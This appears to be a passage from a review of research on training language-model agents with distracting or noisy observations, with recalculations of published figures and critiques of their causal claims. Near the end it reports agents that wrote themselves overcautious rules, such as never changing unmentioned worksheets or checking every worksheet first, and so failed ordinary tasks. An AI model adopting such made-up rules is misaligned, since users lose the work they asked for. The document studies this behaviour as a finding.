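$J$ is between 72% and 84% for the invented selective agent and at most 12% for the invented inattentive one. An average is a poor substitute because it would give the inattentive agent 50%, the same as an agent that succeeds in half of each kind. Mavali and colleagues multiply their two scores instead of counting pairs because the scores cover different sets of attempts.

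The two results together also help to explain a large cost:

| | Adapts to relevant edits | Does not adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Small distraction cost** | Probably selects what matters | Barely reads, or follows a routine |
| **Large distraction cost** | Reads the text but acts on the wrong parts | May struggle with the length or format, or with the task itself |

A test needs several kinds of relevant edit, because an agent can respond to some and miss others. The trained 7B agent that Chen and Chen tested responded to many relevant edits of the observation, but hardly ever to a report that its last action had failed. Meng and colleagues' agent had particular trouble with edits that changed the scope of a statement. For example, it wrongly concluded from "not all six sensors passed" that some had passed. Some of the relevant edits should also be ordinary events, such as finding the bowl on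 a table, so that unfamiliarity can't explain a failure.

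## Training agents on distracting observations

Reinforcement learning in one environment often makes an agent worse in others. Liu and colleagues devised their distractor recipe to reduce this loss. One of their two versions of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 34.4% of WebShop episodes before it trained in ALFWorld and in 15.2% afterwards. When the ALFWorld observations contained invented objects during training, its WebShop success rate fell less, to 23.8%.

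Later studies used harsher noise, such as failed tool calls and misleading documents. One found that training with this noise clearly helped agents, but another found that it made them lose most of what they had learned.

### Why richer observations might help

Liu and colleagues first trained agents in four environments without distractors. Each training run had 150 steps, and in each step the agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. They then tested every agent in the environments other than those it had just trained in and ranked the agents from best to worst in each. The score in the last column is the sum of these ranks for the second version of the model, so a lower score means the agent lost less of its ability in other environments.

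| Training environment | Average characters per step | Average episode length in steps | Sum of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two best training environments combine a lot of text with long episodes. Realism seemed to matter little, since training on pushing boxes around a grid preserved more ability than training on household chores. The researchers suspected that agents rely less on patterns peculiar to one environment when they have to search a long observation for the useful part. Adding text to an environment is easy, but making its tasks require longer plans is hard, so they tested the effect of text.

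Four environments are very few to find a pattern in. ScienceWorld ranked first on the score with less text than Sokoban or WebShop, and the rank correlation between text length and the score is only 0.4. Liu and colleagues themselves call this evidence indicative.

They tested one competing explanation, that agents forget more when they learn more. ALFWorld training raised success in ALFWorld by 60.6 percentage points, while Sokoban training raised success in Sokoban by only 35.7 points. Doubling the Sokoban training increased that gain to 68.4 points, and Sokoban still ranked second.

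### Success in other environments

The main experiment repeated the training with distractors in the observations, starting from both versions of the model, V1 and V2. The table gives success rates in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for the agent trained without distractors and the second is for the agent trained with them.

| Checkpoint | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
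|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| V2 | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| V2 | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
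| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

Results improved in 11 of the 15 comparisons, got worse in three and stayed the same in one. The most consistent result is for agents trained in WebShop, whose success in ALFWorld rose by 7.0 points from V1 and by 8.8 points from V2. The added text was about clothing and shipping, so these agents can't have picked up useful kitchen vocabulary from it.

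The distractors had little effect on success in the training environment itself. The gain from training changed by between −4.0 and +4.0 points.

The results table has no margins of error. Even if every score came from 400 test episodes, the 95% margin for a single comparison would be 4 to 7 points, and any differences between training runs would add to it. Only four of the 15 changes would clearly exceed that margin: the two in ALFWorld after WebShop training, and V1's gains in WebShop after training in ALFWorld and Sokoban. The two falls in Sokoban could easily be due to chance, as could most of the small gains.

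Adding distractors mostly just limited the damage from training. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the agent trained with distractors still did worse than the same checkpoint with no further training. The exception is V2 after WebShop training, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8% in ALFWorld.

V1 had practised in WebShop before the experiment, and V2 had learned from examples in three of the four test environments, which Liu and colleagues call "unseen". Sokoban is the only one that neither checkpoint had trained in, and the four changes there average almost exactly zero. The results are therefore better evidence that distractors help an agent keep old skills than that they prepare it for something new.

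### Recalculating the overall gains

Liu and colleagues summarise each row with one percentage. Let $G_{\text{with}}(e)$ be the success rate in test environment $e$ after training with distractors, and $G_{\text{without}}(e)$ the rate after training without them. The overall change is

$$\Delta_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{\sum_e \left(G_{\text{with}}(e) - G_{\text{without}}(e)\right)}{\sum_e G_{\text{without}}(e)} \times 100\%$$

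For V1 trained in ALFWorld, the two rates add up to 29.2 without distractors (15.2 + 14.0) and 35.0 with them (23.8 + 11.2). That is an increase of 19.9% (5.8 / 29.2), but the printed figure is 32.6%.

| Checkpoint | Trained in | Sum without → with | Recalculated change | Printed change | Text added to each observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | ALFWorld | 29.2 → 35.0 | 19.9% | 32.6% | 83% |
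| V1 | WebShop | 23.6 → 28.8 | 22.0% | 35.5% | 2–3% |
| V1 | Sokoban | 35.5 → 46.0 | 29.6% | 42.5% | 16% |
| V2 | ALFWorld | 50.3 → 53.8 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 53% |
| V2 | WebShop | 39.8 → 53.1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 3% |
| V2 | Sokoban | 67.0 → 70.8 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 16% |

The last column repeats the earlier estimates of how much text the recipe adds, as a share of the average prompt.

All three figures for V2 are correct, and all three for V1 are about 13 percentage points too high. The printed figures may include ScienceWorld, which the table leaves out for V1 because success there stayed near zero. Success in ScienceWorld would have had to rise from zero to between 3% and 5% to account for the difference. The main text also gives V1's ALFWorld figure as 7.0%, which is actually V2's figure.

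Even the corrected percentages make the gains sound larger than they are, because the starting success rates are low. The average absolute gain per test environment was between 1.2 and 5.3 points.

The paper also reports in its summary that switching off written reasoning during training lowered success in other environments by more than 200%, which is impossible because a success rate can't fall by more than 100%. The individual scores do show that reasoning can make a large difference. V2's success rate in WebShop was 30.5% after ALFWorld training with reasoning and 1.0% after training without it, a far larger difference than distractors made. But V1 did better in Sokoban after WebShop training without reasoning, at 17.8% compared with 12.8%.

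### Did the extra information cause the gain?

Liu and colleagues conclude that their results "causally validate" the idea that richer observations make agents more robust. They changed the observations while keeping the tasks the same, which is much better evidence than the ranking of four environments. If the larger gains are real, something about the added text caused them, but the experiment doesn't show that the cause was the amount of information.

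The amounts of added text in the table above cast doubt on richness as the cause. If richness were the cause, more added text should generally help more. WebShop agents got only 2% to 3% more text, and a single clothing advertisement per page doesn't make a web shop much richer, yet V2's largest gain came from WebShop training. ALFWorld agents got by far the most extra text, but for V1 their overall gain was the smallest. The environments differ in many other ways, so this doesn't rule out richness.

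Variation is at least as plausible an explanation. The recipe draws new distractors at every step, so the agent never reads exactly the same page twice. Even if the added text were very short, this would make it harder for the agent to memorise the exact form of an observation and act on that. Robotics researchers have long used random changes to simulated scenes for a similar purpose. Alternatively, ALFWorld agents may have got used to longer prompts, which would help them in WebShop, where prompts are about twice as long.

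Controls with neutral filler of the same length would separate some of these explanations. One group of agents could train with the same neutral paragraph in every observation, another with neutral text that changes at each step, and a third with the recipe's distractors. If the fixed paragraph worked as well as the distractors, length would be enough to explain the effect. If only the changing texts worked, variation would be the better explanation. Liu and colleagues tried neither kind of filler.

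It's also unclear how many of V1's training episodes had distractors, because the paper gives conflicting figures. The experiment didn't test the agents with distractors, so it can't show whether they learned to ignore irrelevant text.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) tested training with distractions, using images instead of text. The researchers trained a robot's control program by reinforcement learning in a simulated world and used an image generator to add random objects to some of the scenes. On new scenes with distracting objects, this program was more robust than one trained without the added objects. It also succeeded more often in the original scenes. The added scenes may have helped partly by making the training data more varied, and that effect is difficult to separate from learning to ignore clutter.

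### Training with user and tool noise

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained tool-using agents in customer service, deliveries and travel. Their method, NoisyAgent, uses a language model to make the simulated user ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. The model also makes tools fail, cut off their output, return misleading information or add unnecessary details. Only the long-winded requests and unnecessary details are distractors in the sense used here.

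The agent makes many attempts at the same task, some clean and some noisy. Training starts with clean attempts only. The program then keeps track of the gap

$$\Delta = \text{success rate in clean attempts} - \text{success rate in noisy attempts}$$

which is the same calculation as a distraction cost. When the gap for a type of noise falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes that noise harder and more frequent. At most half of the attempts are noisy.

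In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns from how an attempt compares with others at the same task. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the attempt's weight is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

NoisyAgent calculates these weights separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed but one of four noisy ones does, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all eight attempts formed a single group, each success would get a weight of +1 and each failure −1. With separate groups, the noisy success gets +1.73 and each clean success +0.58, while the clean failure gets −1.73 and each noisy failure −0.58. The agent therefore learns most from success under difficult conditions and failure under easy ones.

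Chen and colleagues trained two models for 100 steps and compared NoisyAgent with three standard methods that used no noise. The closest comparison is GSPO, the algorithm NoisyAgent builds on. The table shows the average percentage of successes across six service domains. The noisy test is AgentNoiseBench.

| Model | Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 |
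| Qwen3-8B | GSPO without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | GSPO without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Compared with GSPO, training with noise raised success rates by about 4 to 5 points in the noisy test and 1 to 2 points in the clean one. It reduced the drop from the clean test to the noisy one from about 6.5 to 4 points for the smaller model, and from 8.5 to 5.5 for the larger one. Ordinary training had made this drop larger than in the untrained models, because its benefits carried over only partly to noisy conditions.

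The gains in the noisy test are fairly convincing, since every domain improved for both models. The gains in the clean test also appear in every domain, but they are small and could be due to chance, since each model was trained only once. Testing each model four times doesn't measure how much the results would differ after a second training run.

The noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, also closely resembles the training. It shares some authors with NoisyAgent and uses much the same categories of noise, so success on it doesn't show that the agents would cope with unfamiliar noise. The test tasks may have been familiar too. The main text describes artificially generated training tasks, but an appendix lists tasks from the same six domains of the two test benchmarks. But the GSPO agents trained on the same tasks, so familiarity with them doesn't explain why NoisyAgent did better.

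### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. They report the results for the smaller model on delivery tasks.

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Fixed noise level, no schedule | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| No noise | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| No training | 13.8% | 11.8% |

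Adding noise to every attempt almost cancelled the benefit of training, even in the noisy test. Removing the gradual schedule did much less harm, lowering scores by at most 1.5 points. The agent seems to need clean attempts most, probably because success under heavy noise is too rare, or depends too much on luck, to teach it the task.

By contrast, in the settings that Liu and colleagues list for V1, every training episode had distractors and the agent still learned its task normally. This is probably because their noise is much milder. An agent can still succeed after reading a paragraph about dusty jugs, whereas a failed tool call may make success impossible for that attempt.

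On retail tasks in the noisy test, the smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per episode after NoisyAgent training and 13.7 after GSPO. In the clean test, the difference was less than one call. In one example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse. After some tool errors, the untrained model starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return, while the trained agent returns both items. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained agent solved, the untrained model had likewise gathered the right information but failed to take the decisive action. The untrained model had no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary training might have fixed some of these failures too.

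Chen and colleagues didn't train with each type of noise separately, so redundant text might account for a large share of the gain or none of it. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a much larger system, with several types of noise that grow gradually more complex, and reports substantially better robustness. Its training also combines distractors with other faults.

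Lee and colleagues' evidence comes closer to testing distractors alone. They used reinforcement learning to improve their two small models on near-misses, with training distractors drawn from different sources than the test distractors. They also checked for overlap between the two sets, so the models can't simply have memorised which texts to ignore.

### Agents that write down what they learn

An agent can also learn without any change to the model. After a batch of tasks, a language model reads what happened and writes general lessons, such as "check the layout of a worksheet before editing it", which are added to the prompt for later tasks. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary, accidental noise removes most of the benefit of these lessons.

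The researchers compared three methods of writing lessons, each with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on six benchmarks covering spreadsheets, documents, ALFWorld and sequences of related office tasks. The agent worked through 50 training tasks three times and used 30 others to choose the best version of its lessons. The researchers then froze the lessons and tested the agent on new tasks, 80 in most benchmarks. They repeated the whole process three times.

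Without noise, the lessons raised average success by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the method and model. The table shows how much of this gain remained when there was noise during learning but not in the final test.

| Noise during learning | What changes | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The request contains unnecessary background or advice | 42.1% |
| Evidence | Irrelevant or similar material appears beside the correct evidence | 25.5% |
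| Records | About a quarter of the text in the record of each episode is missing | 34.4% |
| Outcomes | Some records are paired with the result of another attempt | 35.5% |

The first two types are the most similar to distractors, and the second did the most harm. In both cases, the task remained solvable, the scoring was correct, and the results were truthful, but the agents still learned worse behavior from them.

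ALFWorld, where the evidence noise consists only of repeated observations, was less affected. Averaged over the six combinations of method and model, success was 89.8% without lessons, 97.9% with lessons learned from clean episodes and 94.9% with lessons learned from episodes with repeated observations. The agents therefore kept about 63% of the gain from clean lessons. Half of the loss came from a single combination, GPT-5.2 with the RethinkSkill method, which fell from 97.1% to 87.9%. Repetition is a mild form of distraction, and these figures don't show how invented objects would affect success.

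### Practice with the same noise

Yu and colleagues tested whether practising with noise helps an agent when it meets the same noise again. They used spreadsheet tasks, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a method called ACE, which keeps a growing list of rules.

| Lessons learned from | Clean test | Test with noisy instructions | Test with noisy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 79.6% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
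| Clean tasks | 90.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Tasks with noisy instructions | 74.6% | 71.3% | – |
| Tasks with noisy evidence | 74.2% | – | 70.0% |

Practice with the same noise made the agent worse in every comparison. Even with lessons from clean tasks, the agent did worse in noise than it did with no lessons. More practice on noisy tasks didn't help either. In one run with noisy training tasks, the clean-test score fell from 76.3% after one pass through the tasks to 73.8% after three, while in one run with clean training tasks it rose from 85.0% to 90.0%.

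These results cover one method and one benchmark. The largest drop was smaller for a stronger model, GPT-5.5 (6.3 points rather than 15.8), but noise during learning still lowered its score in all four conditions.

Some agents became too cautious about distractors. One agent's lessons from training with irrelevant worksheets included a rule that any worksheet the task didn't mention was a distractor and must not be changed. In a later task without distractors, this agent worked out the right value but left it in a spare column instead of writing it into the main table. An agent without lessons and one with lessons from distractor-free tasks both solved this task.

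Cautious rules can also use up an agent's steps. In another case, the rules required the agent to check every worksheet before writing anything. It finished the clean version of a task in 13 steps, but with extra text in the request, it reached the 40-step limit without submitting an answer. These are individual cases, and Yu and colleagues point out that a failure after consulting a bad rule doesn't prove that the rule caused it.

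Bad advice is hard to remove because it is often in the same rule as good advice. One rule learned from noisy evidence combined useful discipline with a warning that came from the distractors, so deleting the rule would also have removed the useful part. The agent cited this rule in 75 of 80 test tasks and solved 56 of them.

### When noise helps and when it harms

The amount of experience is probably one important difference between these studies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an agent made 16 × 8 × 150 = 19,200 attempts during training. The agents that wrote lessons had 150 episodes, with each of 50 tasks attempted three times. Random text is unrelated to success, so over thousands of attempts an agent gains nothing by reacting to it and loses a little whenever it wastes a step. A model that draws lessons from 150 episodes, and often from just one, can easily arrive at a false explanation.

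A written lesson also has a wider effect than a single training update. Reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments, which later attempts can reverse. A lesson such as "ignore unnamed worksheets" applies fully from the next task onwards, even to tasks with nothing to ignore.

Clean experience seems to protect against both problems. NoisyAgent compares clean and noisy attempts at the same task, and it lost nearly all of its benefit when every attempt was noisy. In the study by Yu and colleagues, noisy instructions and evidence affected every training task and the tasks used to choose between versions of the lessons. An agent that has only seen cluttered worksheets can't learn that its precautions are unnecessary elsewhere. But choosing between versions on clean tasks isn't enough. The agents with damaged records and swapped outcomes did that and still lost about two-thirds of their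 gain.

The kind of noise matters too. Labelled advertisements and unreachable pipes are easy to ignore and leave the best action obvious, but a worksheet that closely resembles the right one can lead an agent to form a rule about which worksheets to trust. The studies differ in models, tasks, noise and learning method, so these explanations are tentative. A direct comparison would put the same invented objects into the same ALFWorld games, train one agent by reinforcement learning, have another write lessons, and give both the same mixture of clean and distracting episodes.
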